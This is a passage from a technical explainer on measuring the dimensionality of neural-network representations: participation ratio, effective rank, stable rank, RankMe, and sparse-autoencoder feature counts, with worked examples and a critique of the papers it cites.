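For an artificial network, where researchers can read every neuron, the $1/Q$ term drops out and the estimate is $P\gamma/(P+\gamma)$. The estimate is within 10% of the true value $\gamma$ when the number of inputs $P$ is at least $9\gamma$, so a participation ratio of 500 requires at least 4,500 inputs. When $P$ is much smaller than $\gamma$, the estimate is close to $P$ and mostly reflects the sample size.

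The rule assumes that the true value and both sample sizes are large, that all inputs evoke equally strong responses overall, and that all neurons are equally active. When response strength or neuron activity varies, Chun and colleagues replace $P$ and $Q$ with the order-2 effective numbers of inputs and neurons. If only 20 of the 100 neurons in the example did nearly all the firing, the effective number of neurons would be about 20, and the estimate would fall from 29 to about 13.

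Mazzucato and colleagues had reached a related result for a limited number of trials, assuming normally distributed activity. For independent neurons of equal variance, their formula gives approximately the same rule. A hundred such neurons have a true participation ratio of 100, but a hundred trials would give an estimate of about 50.

### Correcting the estimate

One could solve the rule for $\gamma$, but the answer would be only as good as the assumptions. Chun and colleagues instead remove the self-pairs from the calculation. Write $\Phi_{i\alpha}$ for the activation of neuron $\alpha$ on input $i$. Leaving aside the subtraction of averages, their estimator is

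$$\hat\gamma_{\text{both}} = \frac{\left\langle \Phi_{i\alpha}^2\, \Phi_{j\beta}^2 \right\rangle}{\left\langle \Phi_{i\alpha}\Phi_{j\alpha}\,\Phi_{i\beta}\Phi_{j\beta} \right\rangle},$$

where the angle brackets stand for an average over all choices with $i \neq j$ and $\alpha \neq \beta$. The denominator is the squared overlap of inputs $i$ and $j$, multiplied out neuron by neuron. If two different inputs and two different neurons are used each time, chance agreements are as often negative as positive and cancel on average. Where $i = j$ or $\alpha = \beta$, the product consists of squares and cannot cancel.

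With these restrictions, the numerator and the denominator are each correct on average if the inputs and neurons are independent random draws. Their ratio still has a small bias, because the average of a ratio differs from the ratio of the averages. Subtracting each neuron's average adds terms that involve up to four different inputs, so the estimator needs at least four inputs. The restricted sums take little extra computation, and the total grows with the size of the data at the same rate as for the uncorrected estimate. For example, a sum over unequal pairs is the sum over all pairs minus the sum over self-pairs.

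The draws must be independent, but neighbouring words in a document produce related activations. A sample of 10,000 words from ten documents therefore provides less information than 10,000 words from separate documents. Excluding self-pairs does not correct for pairs of different words with similar activations.

When measurements are noisy, as brain recordings always are, Chun and colleagues present every input twice and take one factor of each product from each presentation. Noise independent between the two presentations then cancels on average, but slow drifts that affect both remain.

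They first tested the estimator on noisy artificial data with a true dimensionality of 50, using sample sizes around those in the worked example. The corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes and was slightly off for very small samples.

Nobody knows the true value for real recordings, so Chun and colleagues tested whether the estimate stays constant as the sample shrinks. They used four sets of responses to natural images: calcium imaging from the visual cortex of mice, two sets of electrode recordings from different visual areas in macaques, and brain scans of people. They drew subsets of the images and of the recording sites (neurons, electrodes or small volumes of brain tissue). The uncorrected estimate changed with the number of images and the number of sites. Correcting only for the choice of images made it steady as the number of images varied, but it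 still depended on the number of sites. With both corrections, it remained nearly constant. This is weaker evidence than a match with a known true value, but the tests on artificial data provide such a match.

The language-model test used Meta's openly available Llama 3, which has 4,096 neurons in each measured layer. The inputs were 483 sentences, each in nine languages, including English, French, Kazakh and Greek. Chun and colleagues took the activation vector at the last token of each sentence, computed the participation ratio separately for each language and averaged the results. Correcting for the sampling of neurons made almost no difference because all 4,096 were available, so nearly all of the change in the estimate came from correcting for the sampling of sentences.

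They also tracked the ratio across layers using a tenth of the sentences, about 48 per language. The uncorrected estimate was far too low, but like the corrected one, it rose towards the middle layers and then fell. The corrected estimate showed finer differences between layers more clearly, which the rule for small samples explains. With 48 inputs, true values of 50 and 100 give estimates of about 24 and 32, so a doubling looks like an increase of a third. If every layer receives the same inputs, an uncorrected comparison usually shows the right direction of a large change but understates its size.

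### What centring changes

The covariance measures variation around the average activation vector $\mu$. Without the subtraction, the matrix of average products is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[x x^\top\right] = C + \mu\mu^\top,$$

and the average acts as an additional direction of variation, often a very strong one. Suppose that a constant offset of length 3 shifts the whole pentagon away from the origin. The five points keep their arrangement, and the covariance eigenvalues are still 0.5 and 0.5. The uncentred matrix has eigenvalues of 9.5 and 0.5, and its participation ratio is 1.1 instead of 2. Layers that end in a ReLU are especially exposed to this, because their activations are never negative and so their averages are positive for every neuron that is ever active.

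Papers do not always make clear whether they subtract the averages. Abbott and colleagues write their matrix without subtracting them, while Rajan and colleagues subtract them a year later. Both papers report the same 2%, so both calculations were probably centred and only the notation differed.

Chun and colleagues distinguish two kinds of centring. Subtracting each neuron's average over inputs gives the task dimensionality, as they call it, which describes how the activity varies across inputs. This is the usual choice and the one the covariance $C$ implies. Subtracting each input's average over neurons gives the neuron dimensionality, which suits questions about how neurons resemble one another. The two values generally differ, but without centring, the ratio is the same whether one compares inputs or neurons.

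The participation ratio also depends on which inputs are used to compute the average. In the Llama test each language had its own average, so any constant difference between French and Japanese sentences dropped out. Pooling the nine languages would have kept such differences, which could add as many as eight directions of variance. If these differences were large, they could dominate the spectrum and make the pooled ratio lower than the ratio for a single language.

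### The version over neurons

Some researchers apply the same formula to the energies of the individual neurons in place of the eigenvalues. For centred activations a neuron's energy is its variance, the diagonal entry $C_{ii}$, and the ratio becomes

$$\text{PR}_{\text{neurons}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i C_{ii}\right)^2}{\sum_i C_{ii}^2}.$$

The participation ratio of the individual neurons' variances measures how many neurons share the activity. It has the same numerator as the trace form, but its denominator omits the squared covariances between different neurons. It is therefore never smaller than the eigenvalue version, and the two are equal only when no two neurons are correlated.

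The two correlated neurons with variance 2 each have a participation ratio of 2 over neurons and 1.6 over eigenvalues. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees aligns them with the principal directions and changes the variances along them to 3 and 1. The ratio over axes then falls to 1.6, while the ratio over eigenvalues stays at 1.6. Some rotation always makes the variances along all axes equal, so the choice of axes can put the ratio over axes anywhere between the ratio over eigenvalues and the number of neurons.

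That dependence is a fault when measuring the shape of the cloud, but an advantage for questions about the neurons themselves, such as how many a researcher could remove with little loss. The neuron version also appears in the small-sample rule, where it gives the number of equally active neurons that a recorded set is equivalent to.

Rotating the activations does not change the eigenvalue version, but rescaling individual neurons does. Many researchers z-score their data first, subtracting each neuron's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Every neuron then has variance 1, so the ratio over neurons equals the width. The eigenvalue version also changes. For example, two uncorrelated neurons with variances of 9 and 1 have a participation ratio of 1.22 before z-scoring and 2 after it. The effect is greatest in layers where a few neurons have far larger variance than the rest. A participation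 ratio from z-scored activations is not comparable with one from raw activations.

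## Effective rank and its competing definitions

The effective rank is an order-1 effective number, the exponential of the Shannon entropy of a list of shares. *The Effective Rank* (Roy and Vetterli, 2007), a signal processing paper, defined it for any matrix. Researchers now apply it to network weights, activations and the covariance of activations. The activations and their covariance usually give different numbers for the same layer, and papers use the name "effective rank" for both.

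### The definition and its purpose

Let $X$ be a matrix with one row for each of $P$ inputs, containing that input's activation vector minus the average vector. Its singular values $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_Q$, where $Q$ is the smaller of $P$ and the width $N$, measure how far the activations spread along the principal directions. Each is $\sqrt{P}$ times the standard deviation in its direction, so $\sigma_k^2 = P\lambda_k$. Dividing the singular values by their sum gives the shares, and exponentiating the entropy of the shares gives the effective rank:

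$$p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \text{erank}(X) = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big).$$

Suppose the covariance has eigenvalues 100 and 1. The singular values are then in the ratio 10 to 1, and their shares are 0.909 and 0.091. The entropy is 0.305, and the effective rank is $e^{0.305}$, or 1.36.

Roy and Vetterli wanted a version of the rank that a computer could minimise. Several problems in signal processing require finding the parameter values at which a matrix loses rank. Methods such as gradient descent rely on small changes in a quantity, but the rank is a whole number and stays constant until it jumps. The usual workaround was to minimise one small singular value, which requires knowing the target rank in advance and is sensitive to noise. Roy and Vetterli compared this with minimising the effective rank for estimating diffusing sources from tomographic measurements,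 where a 3 × 3 matrix should drop to rank 2 at the correct parameter value. Without noise, both approaches found that value. With a little noise (a signal-to-noise ratio of 50 decibels), the smallest singular value barely indicated it, and the effective rank did clearly better.

They also proved that the effective rank lies between 1 and the rank, and that it equals the rank only when all the nonzero singular values are equal. Transposing the matrix, rotating it or multiplying it by a nonzero constant leaves the effective rank unchanged. For covariance matrices $A$ and $B$,

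$$\text{erank}(A+B) \le \text{erank}(A) + \text{erank}(B).$$

If two independent processes contribute to a layer's activity, their covariances add, so the effective rank of the combined covariance is at most the sum of their individual effective ranks.

Roy and Vetterli left open whether this inequality holds for all matrices, but a small example shows that it doesn't. The diagonal matrix with entries 1, 0.001, 0.001 and 0.001 has an effective rank of 1.02, and the one with entries −1, 0, 0 and 0 has an effective rank of 1. Their sum has three equal nonzero singular values and an effective rank of 3. Centring activations can have the same effect. Subtracting the average vector from every row changes the data by a matrix of rank 1 but can raise the effective rank by much more than 1 if the average dominated many weaker directions.

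Roy and Vetterli used a 1960 result by L. L. Campbell to give the effective rank a concrete meaning. The result applies to a random vector whose variances along its $M$ principal directions are $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_M$. Multiplying the components of $R$ independent copies together in every combination gives products that take $M^R$ coefficients to describe. When $R$ is large, about $\text{erank}^R$ of these coefficients are enough to reconstruct the products with almost no error, so each vector has on average $\text{erank}$ significant coefficients out of $M$.

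In this argument the $\sigma_k$ are variances. The variances of a layer's activations are the covariance eigenvalues, which are proportional to the squared singular values of $X$. Applying Campbell's result to the activations therefore gives the entropy of the eigenvalues.

### Why taking square roots raises the count

The singular values of a covariance matrix are its eigenvalues, so applying Roy and Vetterli's definition to $C$ gives the eigenvalue form of the effective rank. Applying it to $X$ gives the singular-value form. Roy and Vetterli illustrated their definition with covariance matrices, such as that of two strongly correlated normal variables, so either form arguably follows the original paper.

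For eigenvalues of 100 and 1, the eigenvalue form is 1.06. The weaker direction has 1% of the variance but 9% of the summed standard deviations, because taking square roots reduces the ratio between the two directions from 100 to 10. For eigenvalues of 10,000 and 1, the singular-value form is 1.06 and the eigenvalue form is 1.001.

The same holds for any spectrum. Raise the nonzero eigenvalues to a power $s$ before computing the shares, so that $q_i = \lambda_i^s / \sum_j \lambda_j^s$. Setting $s = 1$ gives the eigenvalue form and $s = 1/2$ the singular-value form. Differentiating the entropy $H$ of these shares gives

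$$\frac{dH}{ds} = -s \,\operatorname{Var}_q(\ln \lambda),$$

where the variance weights each eigenvalue by its share $q_i$. A variance is never negative, so lowering $s$ from 1 to 1/2 raises the entropy unless the nonzero eigenvalues are all equal. As $s$ approaches 0, the shares become equal and the count approaches the rank.

The singular-value form is therefore more sensitive to weak directions than the other form. That helps if a later layer can amplify them, but it also makes the count more sensitive to noise.

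### Stable rank

The stable rank is the total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue:

$$\text{srank} = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\lambda_{\max}}.$$

The stable rank is the effective number of infinite order, since it equals the reciprocal of the largest variance share. For the eigenvalues 100 and 1, it is 1.01. If the first direction has half the variance, the stable rank is 2, whether the other half belongs to one direction or to a thousand.

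The participation ratio always lies between the stable rank and the square of the stable rank, because the sum of squared shares is at least the square of the largest share and at most the largest share. The participation ratio can come close to the upper limit. In the earlier example of 4,096 equally correlated neurons, where one direction had 10% of the variance, the stable rank is about 10 and the participation ratio is 98.

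*ER-LoRA* (2025), a study of adapting vision models to bad weather, presents stable rank and the entropy of singular values as two kinds of effective rank and notes that the stable rank is never the larger. Combining that with the earlier results gives an order that holds for every spectrum:

$$\text{srank} \le \text{PR} \le \text{erank}(C) \le \text{erank}(X) \le \text{rank}.$$

The stable rank also depends on the matrix used. In general, it is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. For $X$ this is the ratio above, but for $C$ it uses the squared eigenvalues and equals 1.0001 in the example.

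### One name for several quantities

Recent papers use "effective rank" for at least five different calculations. *OpticalRec* (2026), on recommendation systems, follows Roy and Vetterli (2007) in computing it from the singular values of a data matrix. Clark and colleagues credit Roy and Vetterli with the version computed from eigenvalues. *Covariance Kernels on Unordered Pair Spaces* (2026) does too, but it also reports the trace divided by the largest eigenvalue and uses the symbol $r_{\text{eff}}$ for that ratio.

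*Isotropic Yet Undecodable* (2026), on text representations, also uses the eigenvalue form. For eigenvalues of 1.8 and 0.2, it gives an effective rank of 1.38, while the singular-value form would give 1.75. *Differential Functionalism* (2026) defines effective rank as the participation ratio. *On the Necessity of Attention-FFN Split in Vision Transformers* (2026) counts the leading directions needed to reach a chosen fraction of the variance.

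| Quantity | Value for eigenvalues 100 and 1 | Example of use |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of singular values | 1.36 | *OpticalRec* |
| Entropy of eigenvalues | 1.06 | *Isotropic Yet Undecodable* |
| Participation ratio | 1.02 | *Differential Functionalism* |
| Trace over largest eigenvalue | 1.01 | *Covariance Kernels on Unordered Pair Spaces* |
| Directions holding 99% of the variance | 1 | *On the Necessity of Attention-FFN Split in Vision Transformers* |

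A threshold of 99.5% would change the last entry to 2. *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* (2022) avoids some of the confusion by using "effective ranks" in the plural and naming each one separately. *Optimal Estimation of Schatten Norms of a rectangular Matrix* (2021) goes further by labeling each index with its order and whether it starts from singular values or their squares.

The choice does not always matter for comparisons. In *Spectral Coherence Index* (2026), which scores collections of protein structures, the participation ratio and the entropy formula produced nearly the same ranking, with a correlation above 0.95. But a reader cannot set a value from one paper beside a value from another without knowing how each was computed. A reproducible report of an effective rank states:

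- the matrix (activations, covariance or weights), the layer, and whether each row is a single token or an average over many;
- any centring, rescaling of neurons or removal of outliers;
- whether the shares come from singular values or eigenvalues, and the formula applied to them;
- the dataset and the number of inputs, since small samples bias the result;
- any cut-off for small values, and whether the result is a count or a fraction of the maximum.

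### Detecting collapsed representations

Self-supervised learning trains a network without labels. In a common design for images, the network receives two altered copies of a picture, and training makes the two outputs more similar. Giving every picture the same output would achieve this perfectly, so each method needs some way to prevent it. The outputs can still vary in only a few dimensions, which researchers call dimensional collapse, and a low effective rank is a direct sign of this.

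*RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) proposed using effective rank to choose between training runs when no labels are available. Its measure, also called RankMe, is the singular-value form of effective rank, with a tiny constant added to each share for numerical stability. Garrido and colleagues computed it from each network's outputs for 25,600 training images, and tested it on 110 models trained with five methods. For each model, they trained a simple classifier on 11 labelled datasets and compared its accuracy with the RankMe value.

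Among models trained with the same method, those with a higher effective rank usually did better, including on datasets unlike the training images. Garrido and colleagues used RankMe to choose settings such as the learning rate in nine separate searches. The chosen models' accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image collection, was on average 0.3 percentage points below that of models chosen with labels, and at most 1.3 points below. An earlier label-free method, which fits a power law to the spectrum, fell more than 23 points short in one of the same searches.

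RankMe justifies its use of effective rank with a theorem about ordinary rank. A linear classifier cannot raise the rank of its input by more than 1, so a low-rank input limits the training accuracy it can reach until the rank exceeds the number of classes. The theorem does not apply exactly to effective rank. Data with eigenvalues of 100 and 1 have an effective rank of 1.36, but their ordinary rank is 2, and a classifier can compensate for the weak direction with a large weight. The case for RankMe therefore depends mainly on its experiments.

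Garrido and colleagues describe a high effective rank as necessary but not sufficient for good performance. In their experiments on a dataset of car models, the best network trained with one method did not have the highest rank, and a few degenerate networks had full rank. They advise comparing effective rank only between runs of the same method, because other differences between methods also affect accuracy.

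Researchers still use the measure in both roles. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) tracks the eigenvalue form every ten training steps to detect collapse in language models. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) applies RankMe to 30 models, each with an image network and a text network. Enlarging the text network raised the effective rank of both networks' outputs, while enlarging the image network had little effect. The accuracy of simple classifiers followed a similar pattern.

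*LAYERSCOPE* (Arcos-Holzinger, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether effective rank could pick the best layer inside a model, using 21 comparisons across seven video and multimodal models and three tasks. On average, layers chosen by RankMe scored 1.43 points below the best available layer, compared with 2.49 points for always taking the last layer and 3.99 points for layers chosen by the eigenvalue form. The gap between the two versions of effective rank may come from preprocessing rather than the square root, because *LAYERSCOPE* centred the data and rescaled each coordinate for the eigenvalue form but did neither for RankMe.

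Effective rank is a weaker guide to quality when training conditions vary. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small language models and measured the singular-value form of effective rank on the weight matrix that turns final activations into scores for each word. The best models often had a high effective rank, but among models with 28 million parameters and nearly the same loss, effective rank ranged from about 40% to 80% of its maximum. Batch size and weight decay (a training penalty on large weights) strongly affected effective rank but had inconsistent effects on performance.

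### Attention outputs and latents that never activate

A transformer, the standard design for language models, alternates between attention blocks, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which process each token separately. Both add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) measured the effective rank of the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream.

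Each measurement applied the singular-value form of effective rank to 10 million activation vectors after subtracting their average. The main models were GPT-2, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, and the texts included web pages, code and scientific papers. Attention outputs typically had an effective rank of about 60% of the width, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. Sampling error was negligible, as five separate samples from one layer of Llama gave an average of 2,523 out of 4,096 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 0.4.

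The 60% figure was calculated with the singular-value form. The eigenvalue form and the participation ratio would both be lower, so the figure should not be compared with participation ratios from other studies of Llama. Wang and colleagues also ran a test without entropy, in which they replaced a layer's attention output with its projection onto the leading principal directions and measured how well the model still predicted text. Keeping 39% of the directions recovered 99% of the performance lost by setting the output to zero. MLP outputs needed 95% of the directions, and the residual stream needed 97%.

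The residual stream sometimes has a lower effective rank than the attention output, contrary to the usual pattern. In the middle layer of Qwen3-8B, run on code, the residual stream's effective rank was 2,000 and the attention output's was 2,410. The same was true of the smaller Qwen3-4B on general text, with 990 for the residual stream and 1,122 for the attention output. In both models the MLP outputs still had the highest effective rank.

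Attention outputs have low rank partly because of how attention blocks combine their heads' results. In Llama-3.1-8B, each block has 32 heads working in parallel, and each head can write to at most 128 dimensions. Together they could fill all 4,096 dimensions only if no two heads wrote to overlapping sets of directions. Wang and colleagues found that the matrix that projects the heads' results into the residual stream compresses them further. In the abstract of the conference version, *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, they attribute the low rank to the overlap between heads.

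Many latents in sparse autoencoders never activate after training. Wang and colleagues call a latent dead if it stays at zero for 10 million tokens. In a published set of autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B, dead latents were most common at all the attention outputs and the last two MLP outputs, where the effective rank was also low. Wang and colleagues then trained their own autoencoders with several dictionary sizes and sparsity levels. The table gives the results for 32,768 latents, with 64 active on each input.

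| Layer | Activations | Effective rank (share of width) | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Attention output | 2,351 (57%) | 75.7% |
| 7 | Residual stream | 3,664 (89%) | 0.06% |
| 15 | Attention output | 2,506 (61%) | 54.7% |
| 15 | Residual stream | 3,611 (88%) | 8.0% |
| 23 | Attention output | 2,654 (65%) | 56.7% |
| 23 | Residual stream | 3,634 (89%) | 0.09% |

Attention outputs have far more dead latents at every layer, but effective rank doesn't account for all the variation. The residual streams at layers 15 and 23 differ by less than 1% in effective rank, yet the share of dead latents is nearly 90 times higher at layer 15.

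Wang and colleagues suspect that dead latents result from how the autoencoder is initialised. Its latents usually start with random directions spread over the whole space. If the activations vary little along a latent's direction, that latent is rarely among the few that are active, so training rarely adjusts it. To test this, they projected the starting directions onto the 768 leading principal directions of the attention output. In a dictionary of 32,768 latents, the average number of dead latents fell from about 16,100 to 4. Projecting onto a random subspace instead made training worse. In a dictionary of about a million latents, the projection combined with a different optimiser reduced the share of dead latents from 87% to below 1%.

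This experiment is better evidence than the correlation because it changed the autoencoder's starting directions and left the activations unchanged. It also means that latents need not die when the effective rank is low. Wang and colleagues consider the causal mechanism unresolved. Their method helped little when training began with many active latents per input and gradually reduced the number, and they observed the directions drifting out of the leading subspace during that early phase.

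## The entropy of sparse dictionary activations

For the pentagon of five features in two neurons, the participation ratio and both forms of effective rank give 2. To get 5, we have to start from the features themselves or from estimates of them. Bereska and colleagues use the latents of a sparse autoencoder as estimates. Their effective feature count, $F$, is the order-1 effective number of the latents' mass shares, and they divide it by the layer's width to measure superposition.

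### How to compute the count

The calculation needs a sample of activation vectors and a sparse autoencoder trained on the same layer. In symbols, the mass shares, their effective number and the superposition measure are

$$p_i = \frac{\sum_s |z_{i,s}|}{\sum_{j=1}^{D} \sum_s |z_{j,s}|}, \qquad F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad \psi = \frac{F}{N}.$$

Here $z_{i,s}$ is the activation of latent $i$ on input $s$, $D$ is the dictionary size and $N$ is the width. In a language model, each token is a separate input. Like any order-1 effective number, $F$ lies between 1 and the length of the list, which is $D$ here.

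An autoencoder that recovers the five pentagon features gives each latent a fifth of the activation, so $F$ is 5 and $\psi$ is 2.5. Bereska and colleagues describe such a layer as two physical neurons simulating five virtual ones. They interpret a $\psi$ of 1 as the highest value a layer can reach without superposition.

The result depends on the lengths of the latent directions. If one direction were twice as long as the others, its latent would contribute as much to the reconstruction with half the activation, so its mass share would be too small. Bereska and colleagues largely prevent this by using the same weights for the encoder and the decoder. With shared weights, an input of length 1 along a latent direction of length $\ell$ produces an activation of $\ell$ and a contribution to the reconstruction of length $\ell^2$, which matches the input only if $\ell$ is 1.

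### Why absolute activation

The shares could also be computed from squared activations, or from the number of inputs on which each latent is active. Suppose one latent is active on 10% of inputs with strength 1, and another on 1% of inputs with strength 10.

| Basis of the shares | First latent | Second latent | Order-1 effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of active inputs | 0.91 | 0.09 | 1.36 |
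| Absolute activation | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Squared activation | 0.09 | 0.91 | 1.36 |

Bereska and colleagues reject on/off counts because they ignore how strongly a latent activates, and squared activations because they give too much weight to unusually strong ones. They also reject the lengths of the latents' directions, because a latent can have a long direction and never activate.

Their positive argument is that training penalizes the autoencoder's total absolute activation, so a latent stays active only where it improves the reconstruction enough to offset the penalty. They therefore treat total activation as a budget and each latent's mass share as its fraction of that budget.

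An appendix to the paper supports this with a formula in which the activation of a latent is proportional to its contribution. The standard calculation gives a different result. For directions of length 1, setting the derivative of the training loss to zero gives

$$z_i = w_i \cdot r_i - \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

for an active latent, where $r_i$ is the part of the activation vector that the other latents leave unexplained. The penalty subtracts the same amount from every active latent, so weak features lose a larger fraction of their activation. With $\lambda = 0.1$, two equally frequent features of strengths 1 and 0.2 that never occur together get activations of 0.95 and 0.15. The weaker feature's share falls from 17% to 14%, and the effective number falls from 1.57 to 1.49. A feature with a strength below 0.05 would disappear.

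The budget argument also assumes a penalty on total activation. A TopK autoencoder has no such penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest activations on each input. What is limited is then the number of active latents, so the same reasoning would favour on/off counts. Bereska and colleagues suggest that their method could work with TopK autoencoders, but they trained their own autoencoders with the penalty.

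### Tests with known features

Bereska and colleagues tested the method on 100 toy models of the kind that Elhage and colleagues introduced. Each model compressed 20 features into five neurons, and each feature was 30% less important than the one before. The probability that a feature was zero ranged from 0.001 to 0.999 across the models, so the models had different amounts of superposition. The researchers then trained an autoencoder with 40 latents on 10,000 activation vectors from each model, as if the true features were unknown.

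The entropy formula, applied directly to the toy models' weights, gave values that had a correlation of 0.99 with the superposition visible in the overlaps between feature directions. Estimates made through the autoencoder had a correlation of 0.94 with the same reference values. The sum of squared weights, which Elhage and colleagues had used, did as well as the entropy formula on the toy models' weights. On the autoencoders' weights, however, it gave 0.1 to 0.7 features per neuron, when the expected values were 1 to 4.

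The correlation stayed high for most of the penalties, model sizes and dictionary sizes tested. It fell when the penalty was strong enough to suppress features, and when the dictionary was too small to hold the features or large enough to split them.

A correlation of 0.94 is good evidence that $F$ rises and falls with the amount of superposition in these models. It provides little evidence that $F$ matches the true count, since a method that always returned half that count would have a correlation of 1. All 20 features in a given model were also equally frequent, so the experiment barely tested the discount for rare features.

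The toy models are also small. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active on each input. They trained four types of autoencoder, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time. These settings matched the data exactly, which can't be done for a real network.

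When all features were equally frequent, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types of autoencoder recovered almost none, although they explained about two thirds of the variance. In one of these, only three of the 3,200 features had a latent whose cosine similarity to the feature was above 0.8. When the frequencies varied widely, as they do in real dictionaries, TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

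Korznikov and colleagues do not compute $F$, but in the first case, with 3,200 equally active features, its correct value would be 3,200. Any dictionary with 3,200 equally active latents would give this value, even if none of its directions matched a true feature, because $F$ depends only on the activations.

In the second case, the frequencies imply that a perfect dictionary would have an $F$ of about 880, or 8.8 effective features per dimension, while the data contain 32 per dimension. $F$ is lower because it is designed to give rare features less weight. The imperfect dictionaries are a bigger problem. The most frequent 8% of the features account for about 55% of the activation, so a dictionary that recovered only those would have to represent the remaining 45% with latents that match no true feature.

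The small test also has much stronger interference between pairs of features than a wide layer needs to have. Shi and colleagues review a bound under which 20 unit directions in five dimensions must include a pair with an overlap of at least 0.40 in absolute value. For 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, the bound is 0.10. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built from artificial features, notes that random directions in a wide layer are already nearly perpendicular.

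Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, reports a similar failure on artificial features that tend to occur together. None of the 200 trained autoencoders recovered the full set of features, although their reconstructions were nearly perfect. The best match for a true feature typically had a cosine similarity of 0.5 to 0.7 with it, and about ten times too many latents were active on each input. This excess would not necessarily change $F$. If all five pentagon latents were equally active on every input, each would still have a fifth of the total, and $F$ would still be 5.

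### What happens as the dictionary grows

Researchers choose the dictionary size, so $F$ would mean little if it simply grew with the dictionary. Bereska and colleagues compare the problem to measuring a coastline, whose measured length increases as the ruler gets shorter.

They tested this on a small network with 64 hidden neurons. Its input was 12 bits in three groups of four, plus a signal that selected one group, and it had to determine whether the selected group contained an odd number of ones. The task is simple, which limits how many meaningful features there can be. They trained dictionaries of 32 to 1,024 latents with four penalty strengths.

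With $\lambda$ at 0.1 or above, $F$ levelled off as the dictionary grew, although at $\lambda = 10$ the penalty suppressed the features entirely. At $\lambda = 0.01$, $F$ kept growing over the whole range of dictionary sizes. Bereska and colleagues attribute this growth to the autoencoder splitting single features into arbitrary pieces.

The plateau shows that $F$ does not have to follow the dictionary size, but a $\lambda$ of 0.1 won't necessarily produce a plateau in every layer. Multiplying all the activations in a layer by ten multiplies the squared error by a hundred and the penalty by only ten, which has the same effect as dividing $\lambda$ by ten. In this experiment, $F$ kept growing when $\lambda$ was ten times smaller. If two layers have activations of different sizes, the activations therefore need to be rescaled before the layers can be compared fairly at the same $\lambda$.

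Larger dictionaries may not plateau so readily. *ELROND* (2026), a study of image generators, trained dictionaries on 50,000 gradients (the derivatives used in training), with 32 latents active on each. As the dictionary grew from 2,048 to 65,536 latents, the number that were ever active rose from 1,497 to 9,228. Each doubling of the dictionary raised this number by 41% to 49%, with no sign of levelling off. This is an order-0 count and the data are gradients, not activations, so $F$ for a language model could behave differently.

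A general reason to expect growth is that training for reconstruction and sparsity alone favours extremely wide dictionaries, as Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) point out in *Interpretability as Compression*. In the extreme case, a dictionary could have a separate latent for every activation vector in the sample. It would reconstruct each vector perfectly with a single active latent, and $F$ would be close to the number of inputs. They recommend choosing the dictionary that gives the shortest accurate description of the activations, a criterion that penalises very large dictionaries.

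### The results for Pythia-70M

Bereska and colleagues also measured a real language model, Pythia-70M, which has six layers and a width of 512. They ran existing autoencoders, each with 32,768 latents, on 20,000 text excerpts of at most 512 characters. MLP outputs had the highest $F$, followed by the residual stream and then attention outputs. Across the layers, $F$ rose early, fell in the middle, rose again and fell at the end.

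Attention outputs also had the lowest effective rank in most of the models Wang and colleagues measured. This agreement with the low $F$ is suggestive, but the many dead latents at attention outputs may explain part of it. A different initialisation removes most of those latents, so a low $F$ there could reflect how the autoencoder was trained.

The paper gives two figures for the layer with the highest value, MLP 1. The layer-by-layer results show about 10,000 effective features, or 20 per neuron, while the accompanying text gives 5,600 out of 21,000 active latents, or 11 per neuron. The paper does not explain the difference. MLP 1 is probably the second MLP layer, since the paper numbers the layers from 0 to 5. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, lists a dictionary of the same size for this model and appears to use the same numbering.

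Bereska and colleagues report that $F$ levels off after 20,000 samples, but they had no more data to confirm that it stays level. The published values differ by a factor of nearly two, which is a reason to treat both as rough estimates.

### Is it a minimum number of neurons?

Bereska and colleagues make the stronger claim that $F$ is the minimum number of neurons a layer would need to encode its features without interference. They base this on Shannon's source coding theorem, arguing that a distribution with entropy $H$ can be compressed without loss into $e^H$ equally used channels, each corresponding to a neuron.

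For a source that emits symbols with probabilities $p_i$, the theorem sets a minimum average message length of $H$ units of information per symbol, which codes can approach arbitrarily closely. A source with $e^H$ equally likely symbols would have the same minimum. The theorem does not require a separate channel for each symbol.

In the pentagon example, identifying the active feature takes $\log_2 5$, or 2.32 bits. One neuron could transmit this information by taking one of the values 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. Shi and colleagues point out more generally that a layer's width limits how many messages it can carry only once one specifies how precisely its neurons can be read. A neuron that ranges from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.01 has 201 distinguishable values, so two such neurons have 40,401 combinations, more than enough to identify one of 5,600 equally likely features.

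The shares are also not the probabilities of messages, so $F$ does not count the layer's possible states. Suppose ten features are each active on half of the inputs, independently and always with strength 1. Each has a tenth of the total activation, so $F$ is 10, but the layer has 1,024 equally likely states, one for each combination of active features. If instead exactly one feature were active on each input, each equally often, the layer would have ten states and $F$ would still be 10.

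If we set the theorem aside and take interference-free encoding to require a perpendicular direction for every feature, $F$ is generally lower than the number of dimensions needed, because a rare feature needs its own dimension just as a common one does. Two features with shares of 0.99 and 0.01 need two dimensions, but their $F$ is 1.06. Rounding up gives the right number in this case but not in others. One feature with a share of 0.9 and a hundred with shares of 0.001 need 101 dimensions, but their $F$ is 2.19.

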